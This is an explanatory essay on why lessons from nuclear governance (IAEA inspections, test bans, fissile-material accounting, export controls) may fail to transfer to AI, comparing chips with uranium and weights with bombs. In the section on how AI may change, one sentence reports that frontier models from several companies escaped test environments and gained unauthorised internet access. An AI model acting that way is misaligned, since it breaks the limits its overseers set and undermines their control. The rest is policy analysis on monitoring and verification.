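# Why Lessons from Nuclear Governance Can Fail to Transfer to AI

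## The comparison between nuclear technology and AI

The nuclear analogy compares artificial intelligence with nuclear weapons or nuclear power to draw conclusions about how to govern AI. People who use it usually want to borrow a particular instrument, such as an inspection agency, a control on a key material, a treaty between rival powers or a licence that a plant needs before it opens. Each of these instruments depended on particular facts. For example, inspectors can keep accounts of plutonium because it is a physical material that has to be kept somewhere. A fact is an enabling condition if a given policy would not have worked without it, and these conditions do not always hold for AI.

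*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. According to Hatz, nuclear models dominate where the concern is global catastrophe or international security. AI governance also draws on other fields. The European Union's AI Act, for example, borrows from product safety law.

### Who makes the comparison

The best-known proposal came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, their term for AI well beyond human-level ability. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and carries out inspections to detect its diversion to weapons. Under the proposal, any project above a certain threshold of capability,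 or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought the idea might be practicable because outsiders can track computing power and energy use, and they expected companies to adopt parts of it voluntarily before governments acted.

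The week before, Altman had also asked Congress for a new domestic agency to license large AI models, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI*. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, credit him with suggesting an AI counterpart of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear plants. He returned to the idea of an international body at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026), he said the world may need something like the IAEA "for international coordination of AI", able to respond quickly as circumstances change. This was milder than his 2023 proposal, which was mostly about inspection and enforcement.

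Other company heads use the comparison more loosely. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan in July 2026 for a watchdog that would test the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Leading AI firms would fund it, and independent experts would run it. His stated model came from finance, and the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) likens the plan to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. However, Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reported that in talks with his peers, Hassabis compared the body's eventual international role to that of the IAEA. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses nuclear weapons mainly as a measure of scale. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) expected AI to reshape policy as thoroughly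 as the bomb reshaped geopolitics. The institutions he proposes copying tend to come from other fields. He has suggested an agency like the one that oversees American aviation, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff as a precedent for placing outside evaluators in AI companies.

The comparison came up in the contest to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General. On 16 September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, called for the world to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. In her interview, published in Lithuanian in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she warned that a third world war would involve AI as well as nuclear arms, and urged the United States and China to reach an agreement on AI. She did not say which nuclear rules she would copy. Gulf News' *Who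 are the candidates vying to lead the UN?* lists eight contenders, including A-Baki and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. Grossi had told a debate in July that the diffuse way developers build AI models makes an "IAEA for AI" difficult. He preferred a collaborative platform for agreeing rules of behaviour, according to Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race*.

Guterres had proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA some years earlier, but in November 2026 he cited nuclear energy as an example instead. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council that nuclear energy, like aviation and medicine, earned public trust because governments held its makers to account. So "nuclear" can refer to an arsenal that people want to limit or a regulated industry that they want to imitate. It can also refer to an accident, as when the computer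 scientist Stuart Russell said in NDTV's *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others* (2026) that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor accident of 1986, could jolt world leaders into acting on AI safety.

### How a bomb and a reactor work

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power both depend on fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a fissile atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons that can split other nuclei.

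Natural uranium is poorly suited to this because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the fissile kind. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, each of which separates the two kinds only slightly, so the gas has to pass through many centrifuges in series. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to around 90%.

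Plutonium, by contrast, forms inside a running reactor when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Workers can later dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

In a nuclear bomb, conventional explosives drive the fissile material together or compress it until each fission sets off more than one other. Fissions then multiply so fast that the reaction is over in about a millionth of a second. A reactor holds the same process steady, so that each fission leads on average to exactly one more. Control rods absorb surplus neutrons, and the heat makes steam to drive a turbine. The low-enriched fuel in an ordinary power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb.

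Nuclear technology is the textbook case of dual use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Klyman and Piliero see a hard line between the two, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. That fact matters a good deal for nuclear policy, but the line is less clear than they suggest. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and some countries separate plutonium when they reprocess spent fuel for civilian purposes.

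### How an AI model works

Developers use chips, data and algorithms to make a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. They begin with a neural network, in effect a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. At first those numbers are random, so the output is gibberish.

Training changes the numbers. For a language model, the computer takes a passage of text and predicts the next fragment of a word. An algorithm measures the error and calculates how to shift each number slightly to reduce it. The computer repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further on narrower material, such as answers that people have rated or programming tasks that a machine can check.

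All this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which is done on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). People in the field call this computing power "compute". They usually measure a model's compute by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> for frontier models. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a rule applies to a model.

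Training produces a final set of numbers, the model weights, which can be stored like any other file. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips and feeds in a question, and the chips calculate an answer. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training did, although serving millions of users takes a great deal. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run and modify.

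Klyman and Piliero draw a parallel between producing nuclear weapons and producing advanced AI models because both require scarce physical inputs. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced model requires advanced chips. The parallel holds for production but not for what happens afterwards. Fissile material becomes part of the bomb, so a second bomb requires more of it. Chips do not become part of the model they train, so they can be used to train another, and the model's weights can be copied at almost no cost.

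### Nuclear governance since 1945

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August. The institutions and treaties that people now cite as models for governing AI were created over the following decades.

| Year | Institution or treaty | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | Proposed international control of all dangerous nuclear activity; the Soviet Union rejected it |
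| 1953 | Atoms for Peace | President Eisenhower's offer to share civilian nuclear technology |
| 1957 | IAEA | Began to promote peaceful uses and to check that they stay peaceful |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| 1970 | Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) | Took force, to stop the weapons spreading to more states |
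| 1972 | SALT I | Froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Limited defences against missiles; the United States left in 2002 |
| 1975 | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Took over the licensing of American civilian reactors |
| 1975 | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Began to coordinate conditions on nuclear exports |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles; ended in 2019 |
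| 1991 | START I | Cut long-range arsenals; lapsed in 2009 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Would ban every nuclear explosion; has never taken force |
| 1997 | Additional Protocol | Widened IAEA inspectors' access in states that accept it |
| 2011 | New START | Capped deployed American and Russian long-range warheads; expired in February 2026 |
| 2021 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Bans the weapons outright for its members, none of which has any |

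The IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima, and the NPT took effect twenty-five years after. The treaties that limited arsenals were mostly between Washington and Moscow. The Quincy Institute points out that China and the other nuclear powers usually stayed out of them and kept smaller forces.

Several of those treaties are gone. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021. Its negotiators expected a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *Life After New START*, but none followed. The day after it expired, the American under-secretary Thomas DiNanno argued that any future agreement must cover Russia's whole arsenal and take account of China's build-up (summarised in Center for Global Security Research, 2026). The norm against nuclear testing is also under strain. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral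 Arms Control after New START* mentions American allegations of a secret Chinese test in 2020 and President Trump's threat to resume American testing. Anyone who proposes nuclear arms control as a model for AI is therefore proposing a system that has partly collapsed, though the IAEA and the NPT remain.

### What the two technologies share, and where they differ

Writers who compare nuclear technology and AI most readily mention that both are dual-use. Klyman and Piliero give the example of an AI system that helps chemists design new drugs and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

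People probably find the comparison compelling because of the scale of the possible harm. In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who take that risk seriously have few other precedents to consult, and Hatz finds that the case for the analogy often rests on this point alone.

The great-power rivalry between the United States and China over AI also reminds many observers of the Cold War, and both governments regard the technology as a source of strategic advantage. However, most of the scholars in Hatz's review call the competition as a whole a "technology race" rather than an arms race, because AI is not a weapon.

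Both technologies also came out of scientific research, and some of the researchers foresaw dangers. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later. In between, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission results secret and to alert politicians to the danger. Historians of AI policy are interested in those years because they see a similar situation today, in which experts expect a far more powerful technology and disagree about what to do in the meantime.

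Against all this stand five differences:

- Nuclear technology is physical, and the movement of reactors, fuel or centrifuges across a border is fairly easy to notice, whereas a finished AI model is a digital file.
- A nuclear weapon has one narrow function, while AI is a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy as they use electricity, which is why the National Institute for Public Policy calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons to count and cap.
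- Governments built the first bombs, but private companies build most advanced AI: Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from firms in 2023 and two from governments.
- Nuclear programmes move at the speed of heavy construction, while AI models, as Amodei notes, went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.
- Hiroshima showed every government what an atomic bomb does, whereas governments and experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

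## How a difference can block a policy and still teach something

Hatz thinks nuclear history can still help people who want to govern AI despite differences like these, which critics of the analogy usually take as evidence that it has little to offer. If a policy succeeded for nuclear technology because of a feature that AI lacks, anyone considering that policy for AI has good reason to expect it to fail and can identify the cause. That is useful to know before governments spend years negotiating.

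### How researchers use the analogy

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for writing in English, pairing nuclear keywords such as "arms control" with "artificial intelligence", and then checked reference lists. She kept 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she takes to include deterrence theory and Cold War rivalry. She left out works that recommend nothing, mention the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, or only propose extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons.

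The works address four problems:

- How societies first handle a transformative technology, with the years from the discovery of fission to the first plans for international control as the main case.
- How states manage rivalry and the risk of war when a technology offers strategic advantage.
- Which international institutions and agreements might suit AI. The IAEA comes up often here, and most of the analyses stress its limits as a model.
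- How governments regulate safety at home, where researchers study nuclear power alongside aviation, medicines and finance. This is the newest group and the most optimistic.

The review's selection of papers probably favours the analogy. Most people who write a whole paper on nuclear lessons for AI have already decided that such lessons exist, and a short magazine article rejecting the comparison would tend to fall outside the review's criteria. The review is therefore good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but much weaker evidence of how often it leads them to the right answer.

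Much of what writers do with the nuclear comparison doesn't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. For instance, Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, borrows two concepts from game theory, which Cold War strategists used heavily. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other. If they play repeatedly, they can reach a stable outcome, which is how Kluth understands deterrence. He thinks the AI race looks more like chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and a miscalculation kills both. He may be wrong, but that depends on what AI companies and governments stand to gain or lose, not on the properties of uranium.

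A difference can even improve a borrowed concept. Stafford and colleagues, whose model Hatz describes, combined the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with features of a patent race, such as uncertainty and the advantage of finishing first. In their model, investing in safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions. The comparison draws attention to the concentration of power, and it still holds even though the harm from a model comes later, through people who misuse it.

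Nuclear history also widens the range of options that people are willing to discuss. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including an international monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz finds that later writers cite this precedent when they propose something equally ambitious for AI. Such a precedent can persuade people to consider a proposal, but it is not evidence that the proposal would work, since the plans of the 1940s failed.

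### Learning from failure and learning from success

The analogy can also warn people what not to do, and here Hatz puts two different arguments side by side.

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and a rival that is behind in AI could object to a similar bargain for the same reason. This is an argument from similarity, so it works only if the cause of the plan's failure is also present in AI.

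The other starts from a nuclear policy that succeeded and finds that AI lacks the condition that made it succeed. This gives a negative lesson, that the policy is unlikely to work for AI because that condition is missing. The lesson depends on a difference between the technologies, so pointing out that they differ is not an objection to it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If AI shares the cause of a failure, the remedy is to remove that cause, for example by offering better terms to the country that is behind. If AI lacks the cause of a success, policymakers need a substitute for it or a policy that works without it. Hatz's main example, the criticism of an "IAEA for AI", mixes the two. Critics cite the IAEA's trouble enforcing its rules, which could be just as serious for an AI agency, and the difficulty of monitoring software, which the IAEA never faced on this scale.

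Written out, a negative lesson has two premises and a conclusion:

> Policy P worked for nuclear technology because of condition C. AI lacks C. So nobody should expect P to work unchanged for AI.

The word "unchanged" limits the conclusion to direct policy transfer, or copying a rule or institution from one field to another with little change. Most of the difficulty is in the first premise. Any two technologies differ in countless ways, and most of the differences have no bearing on a given policy. For example, plutonium is radioactive and chips are not. This means customs officers can't find chips with a radiation detector, but it has no bearing on a law that makes operators pay for accidents. We therefore learn very little from a list of differences until we know which policy each one blocks, and how.

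### Nuclear test bans as an example

A ban on nuclear tests looks like a promising policy to copy for AI. A government that wants a more advanced bomb will usually want to test it, and a company that wants a more capable model usually has to carry out a large training run. In both cases, banning one conspicuous step ought to slow the technology's development.

A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, which helps test bans work. An underground blast sends out seismic waves. Seismologists can usually distinguish it from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other and shake the ground from side to side. An underwater explosion makes a sound that carries across an ocean. An explosion in the atmosphere produces sound too low for people to hear and releases radioactive particles and gases that drift on the wind.

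The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world to detect nuclear tests. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes this kind of verification as "entirely remote", in contrast to the intrusive inspections under the INF Treaty. The network was still incomplete when North Korea conducted its first test in 2006, and the explosion was probably less than a tenth the size of the one at Hiroshima, yet more than 20 seismic stations registered it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon.

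A training run has no equivalent of the shock wave. It is chips doing arithmetic in a building for weeks or months. The building uses a lot of electricity, gives off a lot of heat, and can be photographed by satellite, but a distant observer cannot tell from any of this whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) contrasts nuclear tests, which are "feasibly trackable events", with AI development, which ends in digital assets such as code and model weights.

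Governments can use distant sensors to check a ban on nuclear tests because explosions send out distinctive signals. AI training runs send out no such signals, so a ban on large runs that relied on distant sensors would probably fail.

Some historical evidence suggests that C mattered. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, they banned tests only where they were fairly confident of detecting violations from afar. They left out underground tests because seismologists could not yet reliably tell small ones from earthquakes, and the Americans wanted more on-site inspections than the Soviets would accept. Detection was not the only consideration, since weapons laboratories on both sides also wanted to keep testing somewhere.

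A ban on training runs might still work if governments could learn of a forbidden run in another way, such as from an employee, records of chip sales or auditors inside the data centre. That would be a different kind of ban, and it would need its own set of conditions to work.

Alternatively, someone might create C for AI. The nuclear case is encouraging because remote detection was partly the result of deliberate work. In the 1960s the United States installed about 120 standard seismographs in some 60 countries, as part of a research programme to improve the detection of underground tests. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites to measure explosions together, which helped settle a long dispute about how to check a limit on the size of tests. Hatz cites Baker's argument that AI agreements could become about as verifiable as nuclear ones if researchers prepare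 the methods in advance and concentrate on chips.

But creating the condition would not be enough. The monitoring network for the 1996 treaty works, yet the treaty has still not entered into force. Panda and McKeon say the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI.

### The case for dropping the nuclear framework

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn draw a much broader conclusion from the differences between nuclear technology and AI. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that nuclear models raise false hopes of controlling the spread of AI and take up time that could go to more practical work.

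One difference between AI and nuclear technology is that AI is more general. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is in weapons.

AI also lacks what Horowitz and Kahn call an excludable input, one that suppliers control and nobody can do without. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel that lets some countries have nuclear materials for energy and denies them to others that want weapons. Such a cartel fails if its customers can get the materials elsewhere. Chips are AI's nearest equivalent to those materials, but Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chips are close enough.

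Finally, the strategic value of AI increases by degrees. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so it makes sense to ask whether a country has the bomb. The value of AI, like that of engines or electricity, depends on how good a country's technology is and how well the country uses it. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might change this by giving its first owner a lasting lead, though in June 2025 they considered the concept ambiguous and unproven.

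The second and third reasons are good negative lessons. Export controls stopped some countries from getting the bomb because the material was excludable, and limiting the number of owners makes sense if ownership is what matters. So Horowitz and Kahn are closer to Hatz than their title suggests. But their reasons count against non-proliferation, which is only one part of nuclear governance. An emergency hotline between two capitals does not require an excludable input, and neither does a rule that operators must show a plant is safe before it opens.

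Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, and on existing regulators in each sector. This approach suits particular uses of a general-purpose technology. A medical regulator, for example, can judge an AI system that reads scans. It is less clear who would deal with dangers that belong to no sector. The alternatives also need to pass the same test as the nuclear models. The FDA approves a drug for a stated purpose after trials on patients with a particular condition. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test, so the generality that Horowitz and Kahn hold against the nuclear analogy is also a problem for the FDA analogy.

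Participants at an expert workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) agreed that AI and nuclear technology differ fundamentally in their origins and risks, and that AI needs new frameworks. Anyone designing a new framework still has to ask what would make it work, and nuclear history is one of the few places to look for answers.

### Conditions that governments negotiated

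Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, distrusts the way people describe the differences between nuclear technology and AI. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, which appeared before Horowitz and Kahn's essay, she challenges the claim, which Klyman and Piliero also make, that a hard line separates peaceful from dangerous uses of nuclear technology. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line lay. When governments settled such questions, they did so through long political, legal and technical negotiation, and they adopted the instruments they could agree on even when more reliable ones were available.

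Uranium enrichment, for example, is a continuous scale from reactor fuel to bomb material, with no abrupt change between them. By international convention, uranium counts as "highly enriched" from 20%. Governments still disagree about whether a country that has promised not to build weapons may enrich uranium at all, and that disagreement is central to the long dispute over Iran.

If Röhrlich is right, some of the conditions that nuclear governance relies on are missing from AI only because nobody has negotiated them yet. AI has no agreed boundary between acceptable and dangerous systems, but nuclear technology had none in 1945 either. Critics who compare the finished nuclear system with the unfinished rules for AI are bound to find AI lacking.

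Some conditions are much easier to supply than others. Negotiators can decide what counts as highly enriched, or how large a training run has to be before a rule applies to it, but not whether an underground explosion shakes the ground. When a negative lesson depends on a legal or political condition, it is worth asking how that condition came about and whether governments could recreate it. Physical conditions are harder to supply and usually require engineering as well as diplomacy.

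### How much nuclear governance achieved

The first premise of a negative lesson also assumes that the nuclear policy worked. But in a September 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval published in Russian, Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche argue that people who look to nuclear governance as a model credit it with successes that are still open to dispute.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, and today nine do. Vermeer counts this among the unequivocal successes of governance. LaRoche and Panda find that treaties and inspectors often had little to do with why countries held back. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, which came with security guarantees and a threat to withdraw military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland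 decided that the bomb cost too much, while Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. The system could not stop India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which were determined to go ahead.

Luck may be an even bigger reason there has been no nuclear war since 1945. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, emphasizes luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials drew up plans to invade Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons the Soviets had there, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

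The recent record of nuclear governance is no better. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the 2026 NPT review conference ended without consensus and that nuclear-armed states are focusing on deterrence at the expense of cooperation.

This makes it easy to misidentify which condition AI governance lacks. If so few countries have the bomb mainly because the superpowers pressured their allies, then it matters less than it seems that inspectors can count plutonium but not model weights, and more whether anyone could put similar pressure on a country or company developing AI. However, LaRoche and Panda's cases do not show that the institutions were useless. Pressure on a government works better when others can find out what it is building, and the NPT gave other countries a promise to which they could hold that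 government. Several causes probably worked together, and Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that scholars have spent whole careers trying to explain why so few countries built the bomb.

We may never know how much each condition shaped nuclear history, because there is only one such history to study. Hatz cites Ord's observation that history has no direct counterfactuals. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the IAEA to see how many countries would have acquired nuclear weapons. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who warn that a single case is a sample of one and that the historical record may itself be biased. Hiroshima, the rivalry of two superpowers and the high cost of fissile material were all present together, so their effects are hard to separate.

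Comparisons within nuclear history, such as the different treatment of underground and atmospheric tests in 1963, help a little, and so do comparisons with other weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate or network of sensors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after joining it. This supports the idea that a ban needs some means of detection, though it is again only one case.

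Negative lessons are easier to establish when they concern how an instrument operates than when they concern its effects. It is fairly easy to show that seismographs detect explosions and that no similar device detects training runs, but much harder to show that test bans, inspections, or anything else kept the number of nuclear powers to nine.

### What changes if AI changes

The second premise, that AI lacks the condition, may be true now but become false later. Vermeer, a researcher at the think tank RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that the best precedent depends on which of three ways AI develops.

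| How AI turns out | Closest precedent | What governments might do |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously dangerous and expensive to develop, with physical assets that inspectors can monitor | Nuclear technology | Agree on shared controls, perhaps through an "IAEA for AI" |
| Low in risk | The internet | Leave most standards to private bodies that work by consensus |
| Seriously dangerous but cheap to develop | Genetic engineering | Build norms with researchers and companies through trusted scientific organisations |

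Vermeer adds that the nuclear model requires the main players to agree that the danger is serious. In 2024, he found that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail that had made nuclear war easy to picture. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that advanced models got out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. LaRoche and Panda doubt that this will create lasting political pressure, because the incidents did no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. In the notes to their podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), they argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

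In the 1970s, biologists worldwide paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and in 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Vermeer attributes the biologists' success to a small community with shared norms and a narrow, technical set of risks. A 2023 open letter called for a similar pause in AI development, but neither condition held there, and even many of the signatories ignored the call.

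A single AI capability can move from one row of the table to another over time. At first, only a few companies with huge numbers of chips can produce it, as with nuclear technology. Then methods improve, or a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, and far more people can use it. Vermeer warns that controlling physical assets may no longer work if people can easily create dangerous models on ordinary hardware. He cites the American attempt to restrict encryption software through export controls, which failed to stop open-source versions from spreading, and expects governments to have similar trouble with open AI models.

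## Controlling fissile material and controlling AI chips

Vermeer's warning about ordinary hardware matters because most plans to control advanced AI by physical means rely on chips. Their supporters often compare chips to fissile material, the part of a bomb that governments have found easiest to control.

### Why bombs depend on their material

Designing a simple nuclear weapon stopped being much of an obstacle long ago. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and within about three years they had a credible design but no plutonium to build it with. In an essay for the workshop that the Federation of American Scientists held in February 2026, Panda points out how lucky it is that just two isotopes of two elements are suitable for the core of a bomb, and that one of them does not occur naturally.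 A country that can get neither cannot build a bomb, however good its physicists are.

Both materials are hard to make. Producing 25 kg of uranium-235 at weapons grade takes about six tonnes of natural uranium. Roughly 5,000 centrifuges of the simplest kind Iran has used would need about a year.

Each bomb also uses up its own supply, and inspectors can measure the material by weighing it, taking samples and detecting its radiation.

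### Significant quantities and the material balance

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of fissile material as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

These figures involve some judgement. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer could manage with less than the IAEA assumes. But the physics of the chain reaction keeps the disagreement within a narrow range, and every serious estimate for plutonium is in kilograms.

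To find out whether a significant quantity has gone missing, a plant's operators and the inspectors draw up a material balance, much as a shop checks its stock:

> Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. It should have 50 kg left. If inspectors measure 49.5 kg, the missing half-kilogram is probably measurement error. If they measure 41 kg, the missing 9 kg is more than a significant quantity, and the operator must account for the difference.

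The method works less well at large plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1%, has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had recorded 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than calculations predicted. Officials blamed waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium the spent fuel had contained, and no one found evidence of theft. Even for plutonium, then, inspectors need cameras, seals and visits as well as accounting. But everyone involved agreed on what they were counting and on how much missing material would be alarming.

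### How chips compare with uranium

The most careful version of the comparison is in an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Uranium goes from a mine to an enrichment plant, which turns it into fuel or bomb material. Chips go from a factory to a data centre, where developers use them to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders could monitor either.

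Sastry and colleagues add in a footnote that the analogy between chips and uranium is inexact, because a chip does the processing and uranium is what gets processed. A chip is therefore closer to a centrifuge, and a data centre is closer to an enrichment plant. Nuclear inspectors can monitor both centrifuges and the enriched uranium they produce, so a country that hides some centrifuges must also hide their product. The product of AI chips is a file, which is easier to hide than uranium.

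| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Need for it | No bomb works without it | Frontier training requires many chips, but fewer over time for the same result |
| After use | Becomes part of the bomb | Free for the next training run |
| Detection | Emits radiation | Emit nothing distinctive |
| Measure of danger | Kilograms of a particular isotope | Number of operations, which means little without the algorithms and data |
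| Civilian users | Mainly power companies and research reactors | Businesses and researchers in most fields |
| Product | A weapon that takes more material to duplicate | Weights that anyone with access can copy |

Chips look easier to control in one respect, because their production depends on fewer suppliers. According to Sastry and colleagues, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. This gives ASML more power over advanced chips than any single supplier ever had over nuclear technology, so a government that can influence ASML can slow down every would-be maker of these chips.

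Civilian use makes controls more intrusive for chips than for uranium. Inspectors can track uranium to a power station without checking how people use the electricity it generates. With chips, dangerous and ordinary computations run on the same hardware, often in the same building. To tell them apart, an inspector has to learn something about the computations of the customers who rent the hardware, including hospitals, banks and rival companies.

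A significant quantity of chips is also hard to define, because the number needed for a training run depends on how long the run lasts. If an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, sustains about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in training, roughly 40% of its peak, then a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could use 29,000 chips for 100 days or 8,000 chips for a year. Non-proliferation specialists make a similar calculation for centrifuges when they estimate a country's "breakout time", the least time it needs to enrich enough uranium for one weapon.

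The amount of enriched uranium is a better guide to danger than the amount of computation. The enriched uranium from 5,000 centrifuges is enough for about one bomb, whose effects are well known, but what 10<sup>26</sup> operations produce depends on the developer's skill. Panda makes this point under the heading "fissile material is not compute". The IAEA can use physics to determine, mostly in advance, how much material is dangerous, but the danger from a given amount of computation also depends on data quality, training methods and model design. He adds that private firms make and distribute the world's chips, whereas states have always had a monopoly on the material in weapons programmes.

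### Copying the weights

The comparison between fissile material and AI chips is weakest after a model has been trained. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 13 minutes. Copying it leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to AI model weights. Information about bomb design also spreads easily, but on its own it has often not been enough to produce a bomb. A person with moderate expertise who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive training stage. Unlike enriched uranium, weights can also be copied and sent to anyone without the sender losing any.

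Weights can spread through publication as well as theft. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasoned at length before answering and came close to the best American models of the time on mathematics and programming. People all over the world downloaded it. Once R1 was public, American limits on chip sales to China did not affect who could use it, and neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government could have recalled it.

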